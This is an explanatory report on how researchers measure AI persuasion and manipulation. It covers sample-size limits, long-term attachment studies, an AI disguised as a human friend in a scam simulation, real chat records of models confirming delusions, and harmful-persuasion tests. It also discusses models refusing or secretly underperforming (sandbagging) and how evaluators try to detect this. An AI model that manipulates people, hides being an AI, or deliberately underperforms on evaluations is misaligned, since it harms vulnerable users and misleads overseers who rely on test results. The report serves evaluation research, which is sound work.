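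A case of harm does not prove that the model caused it, because people also lose money and fall ill for other reasons. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 would come to harm anyway and the model doubles that to 2 in 10,000. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues needed seven months to run their four experiments, which had fewer than 7,000 participants to persuade.

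The upper bound from the rule of three also applies only to the amount of exposure that participants had. If each conversation carried an independent risk of 1 in 3,400, someone who had a hundred conversations would face a total risk of about 3 per cent.

All these figures hold only if the researchers measured the harm and the sample resembles the users. The DeepMind studies measured changed beliefs and small commitments, so they could not have counted lost savings or a breakdown weeks later. Their results therefore put no upper bound on those harms, however many people took part.

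It is just as doubtful that participants resemble the public, because susceptibility varies. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* reports that people who trust language models more, and who are more agreeable and extraverted, are easier to influence. Paid volunteers may include fewer or more such people than the public does. Ethical screening creates a larger gap. Suppose that 1 user in 100 is in acute distress, and that a model seriously harms 1 in 100 of those users and nobody else. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 people in a billion. A study that excluded everyone in acute distress would find no cases, even with a million volunteers.

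## Long contact and vulnerable people

Ethics committees are most cautious about long contact with a manipulative model, and about participants who are lonely, ill or otherwise easy to exploit. Some researchers have still run studies that lasted a week or more, or that involved older volunteers, by keeping every other part of the study mild. The rest of the evidence comes from records of real conversations and from people caught up in scams.

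### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations might change someone's mind a little at a time. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
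- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With three groups of equal size and no adjustment for people's starting views, the 95 per cent interval for the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12.

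The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, but this explains only part of the difference between the open and covert effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained a month later. If the effect of Kalla's open conversation faded at that rate, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect.

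The covert average also depends on how often the policy came up. If it came up with only one participant in eleven, and the argument moved those people as much as the open conversation did, the average would be about the same. The average matters to a political campaign, but someone assessing a model's ability needs to know how the argument affected the people who heard it.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbot persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The study is good evidence against the idea that the effects of covert political argument build up over time, at least over eight weeks and on one policy.

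It is much weaker evidence about fraud or emotional dependence. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, whereas a scammer can spend weeks gaining someone's trust and then choose when to mention money. Emotional dependence needs no particular topic, because every friendly conversation can contribute to it. A chatbot could also isolate someone by gradually discouraging them from seeing friends, and a survey about economic policy would not detect that. An average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could also mean that 3 or 4 people in 100 moved by a full standard deviation while nobody else moved. A change in so few people hardly matters in politics, but it matters in fraud because they are the ones who are harmed.

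### A month with a model that seeks a relationship

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute studied attachment directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions a month later.

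The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activations. Adding it made the model seek a relationship by joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things and gradually disclosing more about itself. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model and was randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy.

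The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month.

| What participants reported | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 |
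| Relying on the model between sessions | +2.7 |
| Being comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A single-session study would have overstated how much people go on enjoying such a model and missed their growing attachment to it.

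Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions, and people reacted less well to more intense ones. An evaluator who just told a model to be as affectionate as possible could therefore underestimate how attached people could become to it.

People who discussed personal matters relied on the model more than those who discussed policy. The gap was 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health.

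Kirk and colleagues kept the risk low with informed consent, ethics committee approval and continuous monitoring. The sessions were also short. Twenty of them total between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, and a heavy user of a companion app could use it for that long in one evening. A third of the participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, so the experience was not new to them.

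The study measured whether people became attached, but not whether a model could use the attachment to get money or change an important decision. The differences in the table are also partly due to how unappealing the cold versions were, and would probably be smaller in a comparison with the ordinary model.

Researchers can learn about vulnerable people without recruiting only them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that examined whether participants who were very lonely or had mental health difficulties were more susceptible to a chatbot's social effects. It also cites evidence that a relationship with an AI takes about a week of regular contact to form, so most persuasion experiments end long before one could form.

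### A week with a false friend

Romance-baiting scammers win someone's trust by text message over weeks or months, then persuade them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the trust-building stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Their study is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical romance test that an ethics committee would have rejected.

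The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days, without knowing that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed agendas based on scammers' playbooks.

The AI partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To disguise it, the researchers' software split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, delayed replies, kept it offline overnight and started conversations after long silences. One sentence in the prompt was enough to make the model hide that it was an AI.

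On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human. Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. One called the contact "almost addictive".

These results are striking but uncertain, because only 22 people finished the study after 10 of the 32 who enrolled withdrew. The percentages therefore compare about ten people with four. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3 per cent of the time if those four installed both apps, and about 18 per cent of the time if none of them did.

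The two requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners had six hours of training, and far less experience and pressure to succeed than a professional scammer. The comparison may therefore overstate the AI's effectiveness relative to humans. It also provides little evidence of the AI's absolute effect, because the study had no condition in which a stranger made the same request without a week of friendly conversation first.

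The ethics board approved the deception because it judged the risk to be no greater than in everyday online messaging, where people cannot be sure who is writing to them. Gressel and colleagues screened out volunteers in severe distress, kept all conversations platonic, and banned links, pictures and calls. Software flagged certain keywords, staff read the chats twice a day, and rules specified when to stop a conversation and refer someone for help. Afterwards, the volunteers learned of the deception and could have their data deleted, and nobody reported harm.

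The board's comparison with everyday messaging is only partly convincing. Strangers online lie about who they are, but few follow a seven-day plan for gaining someone's trust. The safeguards are a better reason for approval, though they also limit what the study can show. The volunteers risked no money, and the experiment stopped where a real scammer would begin to steal.

### Phishing emails to older volunteers

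Phishing can work without a relationship if a message is convincing enough to make someone click on a link. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. Reuters journalists helped recruit and interview the volunteers. One email, written by Meta's AI, offered free coffee at a charity event.

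Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and 12 of them (11 per cent) clicked on a link. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 18 per cent. Emails by Meta's models had the highest click rate, with 8 clicks from 91 emails, while OpenAI's GPT got none from 33. The GPT sample is too small to show that GPT writes worse phishing emails. By the rule of three, its true click rate could be as high as 9 per cent, about the same as the rate for Meta's models.

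Heiding and Lermen had approval from an institutional review board. The volunteers had agreed to join a behavioural study on emails, but did not know which emails belonged to it. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the study, so the deception was very short and no one handed over a password or money. Several volunteers said they appreciated the lesson.

Not everyone who clicks on a phishing link would lose money. Some would grow suspicious when a website asked for their bank details, and a bank may stop the payment. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently avoided losing money in a real scam only because his bank declined the transaction. On the other hand, the volunteers may have been more careful than usual, because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. The study also included no emails written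 by human scammers, so it cannot show whether AI makes phishing more effective or only cheaper.

The stakes outside the study are much higher. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 each. No ethics committee would let researchers test directly how much of such a sum an AI could get from a participant.

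### Records of real conversations

AI companies hold records of conversations that researchers could never ethically arrange. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using a tool that labels and summarises them while protecting users' privacy. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with the model's, or leading them to hand over personal decisions and actions. This overlaps with manipulation but is broader. A model that confirms someone's delusion may only be telling the person what they want to hear, without pursuing any goal that an experimenter or operator has set.

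Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common severe form, appearing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which is about 5,000 in a sample of 1.5 million. An experiment with 1,000 conversations would include about three such conversations if the researchers did not screen those people out.

The records also contain patterns that few experimenters would think to test. Claude confirmed some users' elaborate stories of persecution. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending each one and which psychological tactics to use. In those conversations, the person most exposed to manipulation was the recipient, who does not appear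 in the record.

In some cases, Sharma and colleagues found evidence of actual harm. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and then acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, writing things such as "it wasn't me". But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that waited for complaints would miss many of these conversations.

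Without a control group, such records cannot show how much harm the model caused or how many people it helped. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and some would have done the same things without it. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment among vulnerable users, but that would be expected whether Claude made them worse or attracted people who were already struggling.

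The outcome is usually unknown as well. For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, and they could not follow users after it ended. A user who sent their savings to a stranger the next day would look the same as one who did nothing. A count of potential harm therefore includes many conversations that led to no harm. It can also miss harm that builds up over many conversations, none of which looks severe by itself.

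Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because Claude changed or because different people gave feedback, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

Outsiders cannot check the conversations, and a company can choose which analyses to publish. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results about its own product. Companies with worse results may not do the same, so the published rates are a poor guide to chatbots in general, especially those people use mainly for companionship.

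### Evidence from scams and lawsuits

People who have worked in scams can describe outcomes that chat records leave out. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they then interviewed said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history.

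The insiders described fraud carried out by people and models together, and none described a model running the whole scam. They said that trafficked workers still cost less than the models, and that senior staff handled the final stage, in which the victim hands over the money. A test of a model working alone does not measure what such a team can do, and the team might succeed where the model would fail.

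These interviews show that criminals find the models useful, but not how many more people have become victims because of them. The researchers found insiders through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe. Workers still trapped in a compound could have given different accounts.

Victims' reports also miss cases, because many people are too ashamed to report a scam, and those who still believe the relationship is real do not know there is anything to report. The FBI's totals do not separate fraud that used AI from fraud that did not.

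Concerns that models put engagement before safety have led to lawsuits after the deaths of young users, as Kirk and colleagues note. Lawsuits can provide detailed individual histories, including months of messages and what happened afterwards, which neither a short experiment nor an anonymous transcript can do. But only the worst cases are likely to reach a court, and each side chooses its evidence to win. Researchers can learn from these cases about dangers they had not considered, but cannot use them to estimate how common those dangers are.

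### The missing effects in politics

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds almost no visible results from political campaigns' and intelligence agencies' use of AI models to persuade people. Both should be getting such results if the models persuade people better than experts do.

Tadepalli starts with the American midterm elections of 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how some campaigns also used AI to text voters. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

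Foreign influence operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many faked engagement by having ChatGPT reply to their own posts.

Tadepalli's explanation, like Simon's, is that attention is scarce outside experiments. Participants in a study volunteer their attention and trust the source by default. Kalla's experiment had a control group, so it supports this explanation with better evidence than any election can provide.

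The election results are the weakest part of the argument. An AI-made campaign advertisement is still an advertisement, so its failure is weak evidence about conversations. A four-point polling error can also have many causes and could easily hide a small effect in the other direction.

At the reported rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies, and between 170 and 340 people would stay in the conversation for an hour. If those long conversations were as effective as Kalla's open one, which had an effect of 21 percentage points, the campaign would win over between 36 and 71 people. That is less than 0.1% of the voters texted, too few for any poll to detect. So the model could be highly persuasive in conversation and still make no visible difference to an election.

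OpenAI can report only the influence operations it has discovered, and clumsy ones are easier to discover. This makes the absence of successful operations from its reports weaker evidence that none exist, though it does not prove that any do.

Defenders of the experiments can also point to real actions, such as the petition signatures and donations that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Those participants had been paid for their attention, so the results do not refute Tadepalli's explanation. They do show that getting attention was the main obstacle, and that the models could persuade attentive people to act.

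That obstacle matters much less for fraud and companion chatbots, and Tadepalli limits his argument to political and social media persuasion. Defrauding just 36 people out of 100,000 would bring in about $1.2 million if each lost the average amount in the FBI's figures. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that seemingly failed attempts can still create doubt and can influence vulnerable people whom the testers never considered.

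The absence of effects is therefore good evidence that AI persuasion has not yet transformed elections. It does little to show that a model can't manipulate people, because a persuasive model that nobody listens to would leave the same election results as an unpersuasive one.

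## When the model refuses or holds back

Models often decline to manipulate people, so a low score may reflect safety training rather than inability. A model that never tries to persuade anyone scores the same as one that tries and fails. Researchers would still have this problem even if they could run studies with high stakes and months of conversation.

### Attempts and successes

In a test that counts successes, the score is roughly the product of two numbers:

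score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting

A model that attempts 40 per cent of its tasks and succeeds in half of those scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as a model that attempts every task and succeeds in a fifth of them. The share attempted measures willingness, and the success rate among attempted tasks comes closer to measuring ability. A model that attempts only 5 per cent of its tasks scores at most 0.05, however persuasive it is.

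The formula assumes that a declined task has no effect on the target. That is reasonable for a direct refusal. An indirect refusal, where the model does something other than what it was told, can look like an ordinary answer and can even push the target in the opposite direction.

Researchers have no standard way to score refusals. Of the seven academic studies whose tests Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, five do not mention refusals, one counts them as failed outputs, and one reports them separately as a safety result. Testers outside this field have the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators of Claude Fable 5 chose between a "pure" measurement of the model and a "practical" one that included refusals and answers from a weaker substitute, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to the substitute only in a separate log,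 so an evaluator who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

### What refusals do to a ranking

The average rank correlation between automated persuasion tests was 0.25 when refused attempts scored zero. When Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded refused and empty attempts, the correlation rose to 0.34. Two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, caused most of the difference. Only seven of the 135 combinations of test and model had a refusal rate above a quarter. Six of those involved one of these two models, and five of the six were on manipulation tasks.

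Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every conversation in which it had to play a con artist. It also refused every round of a game in which the model tries to get a simulated target to say a secret codeword without noticing. It finished in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Judged only by its manipulation scores, it would wrongly appear to be one of the weakest persuaders in the group.

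The tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with one another (0.56 on average). The manipulation tests were almost uncorrelated with one another (0.03) and with the rational persuasion tests (0.06). This split may be due to chance, because there were only eight reliable tests and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the eighteen groupings they had tried. But refusals are a plausible cause, since excluding them shrank the gap between the two kinds of test by more than half.

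Agreement was worst among the five frontier models, where regulators need it most. The average correlation there was zero, compared with 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers.

### A false claim, argued or corrected

One of the nine tests shows how misleading a raw score can be. Each model received 120 factual questions, each with a false answer to defend. For every question, it had to write eleven paragraphs of misleading evidence, each using a different persuasion strategy, for a total of 1,320. GPT-4.1 mini, playing the target, read each paragraph and answered the question. The model succeeded if the target gave the false answer.

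OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused directly, but it corrected the false claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would not count those corrections as refusals. When the model argued for the claim, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, while the median across the models was 63 per cent. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that attempts 88 per cent of the paragraphs and succeeds at the median rate.

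| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Share attempted | 36% | 88% |
| Success rate when attempting | 91% | 63% |
| Approximate score | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Highest possible score if it had attempted everything | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The invented model gets a much better score although it persuades less well when it tries. Across the whole test, models that declined more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.81. The share of paragraphs that models declined, directly or indirectly, ranged from 12 per cent for LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 to 84 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models declined more often, so they tended to score lower, but they scored higher when Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. The original scores could therefore be misread as showing that models become worse at deceiving as they become more capable.

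Counting only attempts has its own bias, because the model's behaviour determines which tasks count. Suppose half of the false claims are obscure and half contradict well-known facts. A model succeeds with 90 per cent of the obscure claims and 30 per cent of the others, or 60 per cent overall. If it declines every claim that contradicts a well-known fact, its success rate among attempts rises to 90 per cent without any change in its ability. Counting only attempts can also understate a model's ability. If the model declines to deceive people who seem vulnerable, the remaining participants are harder to deceive, which lowers its success rate.

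The last row of the table shows the scores each model could have received if it had argued for every claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's score could range from 0.33, if it failed on all the claims it actually corrected, to 0.97, if it succeeded on all of them. The invented model's range is only 0.55 to 0.67. GPT-5.6 Sol would still be the better persuader overall unless its success rate on the claims it corrected were below about 47 per cent. That seems unlikely, since it succeeded 91 per cent of the time on the other claims, but the test cannot rule it out.

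Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing only conversations in which the model would have argued either side. In the experiment where GPT-4o had to be truthful about conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues worked out how the model would have responded to each participant if told to argue the opposite side. They then compared only conversations in which it would have promoted the theory if asked. Within this group, promoting a theory still moved beliefs about 3 points less than rebutting one (interval 0.1 to 6.1), so the difference did not come only from which theories the model agreed to promote.

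Matching works only if enough tasks remain. In the con-artist test, no conversation produced a usable attempt from all fifteen models. If a model always declines a task, no statistical correction can recover its ability on that task. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks and reporting refusals separately from success, which at least lets readers see how much a score depends on whether the model made an attempt.

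### Refusals that persuade in the opposite direction

Scoring refusals as zero can overstate a model's manipulative effect. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it did so in 21.4 per cent of conversations, refused outright in 15.6 per cent and argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average.

GPT-5.2's score of −14 is good evidence that the model can change minds, but it doesn't measure how well the model can promote falsehoods. If the other conversations had no effect on average, those in which it argued against the theory must have lowered belief by about 22 points. An inability argument based on the negative score would therefore be about a model that had just shown considerable persuasive power. How well it would promote a conspiracy theory if it tried is much less certain, because it would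 have complied in only about 34 conversations if participants were spread evenly over the experiment's eight groups.

A smaller share of indirect refusals can also distort an average. In the 15 per cent of conversations where the truthful version of GPT-4o failed to promote the theory, belief fell by 14.4 points, which lowered the average effect by about 2 points.

When a model nearly always complies, refusals barely change its average effect. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories in 97 per cent of conversations and Gemini 3 Pro in 88 per cent. Dividing their average effects by these shares raises Claude's from 23.2 to 23.9 points and Gemini's from 16.1 to 18.3. Refusals therefore explain little of the difference between the two models.

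### How often models attempt harmful persuasion

Researchers can measure whether a model tries to talk people into terrorism, because this requires no human target, but they cannot ethically measure whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests for such attempts with 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless facts to clearly harmful acts such as torture. The model had three rounds to persuade GPT-4o, which played a user who disbelieved the statement. GPT-4o also judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate program identified outright refusals.

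Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless statements. On the clearly harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it about 30 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. GPT-4o attempted it on 59 of the 100, but refused every time the researchers asked it to help the user carry out the same acts. A model's refusal to assist with a crime therefore does not reliably predict whether it will encourage someone else to commit it.

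Some models neither complied nor openly refused. When told to persuade a user to set up fake profiles to exploit minors, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B instead described how police use such profiles to catch offenders. Unlike a score based only on success, the three-way classification separates this kind of indirect refusal from a failed attempt to persuade.

These rates are now mostly out of date because developers keep changing their models. After FAR.AI reported its findings to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions, according to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also made far fewer such attempts than earlier models. Google's later Gemini 3 Pro, however, complied with almost every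 request in the February 2026 update by Kowal and colleagues.

A model's settings can also change how often it attempts harmful tasks. Gemini 3 Pro attempted about 90 per cent of them when set to reason little before answering, but only about 25 per cent when set to reason at length. If half of its attempts succeeded in both settings, its score would still fall from 0.45 to about 0.13. Shortening the prompt had a smaller effect. The attempt rate was 75 per cent when the prompt left out a sentence that described the task as research and another that told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

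Longer conversations contain a smaller share of persuasion attempts. Over ten rounds, Kowal and colleagues saw models drift into other subjects or start flattering the user. A longer test gives a model more time to persuade, but the model may use a smaller share of that time to try.

A model's willingness to manipulate can also complicate comparisons between generations. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and that the study had too few participants to tell whether the increase was real. They think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more effective. Even if the increase is real, part of it could come from the model trying to manipulate people more often rather than persuading them better when it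 tries.

### Weak effort

A model can also attempt a task but perform below its ability, for example by giving bland arguments or giving up at the first objection. The formula does not distinguish this from inability, because a weak attempt still counts and lowers the success rate. Reporting refusals separately does not solve this problem.

The model may have held back in Google DeepMind's health studies. The persuasive cards shown to the control group explain part of its poor result, but Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safeguards on health topics also contributed, perhaps by making it stick more closely to the information in its prompt.

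Their results offer some support for this suspicion. The published figures imply that explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of opponents who switched sides from about 40 to 55 per cent in health, but only from 62 to 65 per cent in finance and from 45 to 49 per cent in policy. One would expect the larger rise in health if the model held back there without those instructions. However, the goal-only prompt also forbade deception, which may have mattered more for invented supplements.

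Automated judges are little help in detecting weak effort. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade with varying intensity and had an automated judge identify the level. The judge agreed with human raters 84 per cent of the time on whether a message was an attempt to persuade at all. But it identified the right level out of 100 for only 1 or 2 per cent of messages, about as often as guessing would.

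Even the measured attempt rate depends on which model judges the conversations. Across five judging models rating the same conversations, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics ranged from 56 to 65 per cent. If a model scored 0.30 on those tasks, its estimated success rate when it made an attempt would be 54 per cent using the lowest attempt rate and 46 per cent using the highest.

A developer can also deliberately weaken a model's output. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that these could work by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a little extra training. Anthropic disclosed the safeguards but did not tell users when they were active. After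 protests, it switched within days to visibly passing such requests to a weaker model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated two days after the release, notes that an earlier version had described the original safeguards.

Those safeguards were unrelated to persuasion, and there is no evidence that any company has secretly weakened a model's persuasive arguments. But one possible reason for secrecy would also apply to manipulation. Attackers who see a refusal know their prompt has failed and can keep changing it until it works. If a company hid such a safeguard, an outside tester would see only a mediocre argument. The company could test the model with the safeguard switched off.

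### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it can. Sandbagging is more dangerous than refusal for anyone relying on the result. A model trained to refuse will usually refuse ordinary users as well, so its low score is some evidence of how it behaves in practice. A model that underperforms only when its input looks like a test may manipulate people effectively as soon as the test is over.

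Multiple-choice tests can help detect deliberate underperformance. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, which suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this principle to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the method can fail even where it should work best.

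Persuasion tests have no correct answer for a model to avoid, so they lack such a benchmark for detecting sandbagging. An unpersuasive model has an effect of about zero, and a sandbagging model could get the same result by making dull arguments. An effect well below zero, like GPT-5.2's, does indicate a cause other than inability, but GPT-5.2 argued openly for the opposite side, which anyone who read the transcripts could see.

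Asking the model whether it is holding back does not work either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed in response to three of them, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in response to six. A confession is therefore weak evidence. So is a denial, since a model that hides its ability could also lie about hiding it.

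Some researchers practise detecting sandbagging on models known to do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that performed at full ability only when given a password, and another team had to identify them without the password.

A more promising approach is to change what the model is told about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave models the same questions twice, once plainly and once with the claim that they stood in for a test of dangerous capabilities. The second prompt also told the models that a high score on such a test would lead to their modification, and that they should secretly underperform. The researchers counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model answered correctly in the plain version and incorrectly in the other, and another model judged from the transcript that the error was deliberate. Because the prompt supplied the motive,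 the method measures whether a model will sandbag under those conditions, not whether it sandbagged on an earlier test.

Adapting this to persuasion would require many participants. Researchers can ask a model the same question twice, but they cannot retest an argument on someone whose mind it has already changed, so they would have to compare separate groups. Suppose a model moves people by 8 points when its prompt describes an ordinary debate and by 6 points when the prompt mentions a dangerous-capability test. If the standard deviation of people's changes is 20 points, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even if they found no difference, the model could be treating both versions as tests and underperforming equally in both.

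## Models without refusal training, and models trained to persuade

Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but hasn't been trained to decline harmful ones. This raises the share of tasks the model attempts but doesn't improve its arguments. Participants also talk to a model without one of the usual protections.

### What a helpful-only model is

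In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. In post-training, the developer teaches it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only version has the same pre-training as the released model but is not trained to refuse harmful requests. For its model o1, OpenAI made a "pre-mitigation" version that never had the additional safety training. Anthropic describes its helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as models with the harmlessness training removed.

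Testing a model "without safeguards" can also mean switching off only the filters and monitoring that a company runs around its product, while the model keeps all its refusal training. Many of the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from tests of this kind, so they do not describe a helpful-only model.

Few outsiders use a helpful-only version of a leading model. OpenAI screened nine specialists, trained them and gave them a 20-question quiz before letting them question pre-mitigation o1 about nuclear and radiological weapons. The specialists rated 10 of their 42 conversations as medium risk and the rest as low. The released o1 refused every prompt with a medium or high rating, so testing only that version would not have shown what the model knew. Academic researchers usually have only the released version, so it is mainly developers who can measure ability separately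 from willingness, as Dementaviciute and colleagues point out. Outsiders can remove the refusals from some models, so a developer cannot assume that someone misusing a model will encounter them.

Using a helpful-only version changes a model's score more if the released model often refuses. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted harmful persuasion less than 10 per cent of the time. A model that attempts 10 per cent of its tasks and succeeds in 30 per cent of those attempts scores 0.03. If a helpful-only version attempted every task with the same success rate, it would score 0.30. Gemini 3 Pro already complied with almost every request, so a helpful-only version would score about the same.

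### What developers have published

OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024, compares the persuasiveness of versions with and without safety training. In one test, people read pairs of short political messages and chose the more persuasive one. The version without safety training, called "pre-mitigation", won 47.1 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two were about equally persuasive. OpenAI left out the released o1 because it refused the task. Scoring those refusals as zero would have made the released model look incapable of something the other version did well.

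Safety training made less difference in OpenAI's con-artist game, MakeMePay, in which GPT-4o played a target with $100. The released o1 got a payment in 27 per cent of 1,000 conversations, and the pre-mitigation version in 24 per cent. This difference could be due to chance (the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 7 percentage points). The released version collected less money overall because its average payment was about $15, compared with $21. For the related models o1-mini and o1-preview, safety training significantly reduced both the number of payments and the amount.

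OpenAI's codeword game avoided refusals in a different way, because asking a model to play a game didn't break the company's policies. This no longer works with every model, since Claude Fable 5.1 refuses to play. No model tried to persuade a person in conversation in any of OpenAI's four persuasion tests. People only read and judged short texts, and GPT-4o played the target in both games.

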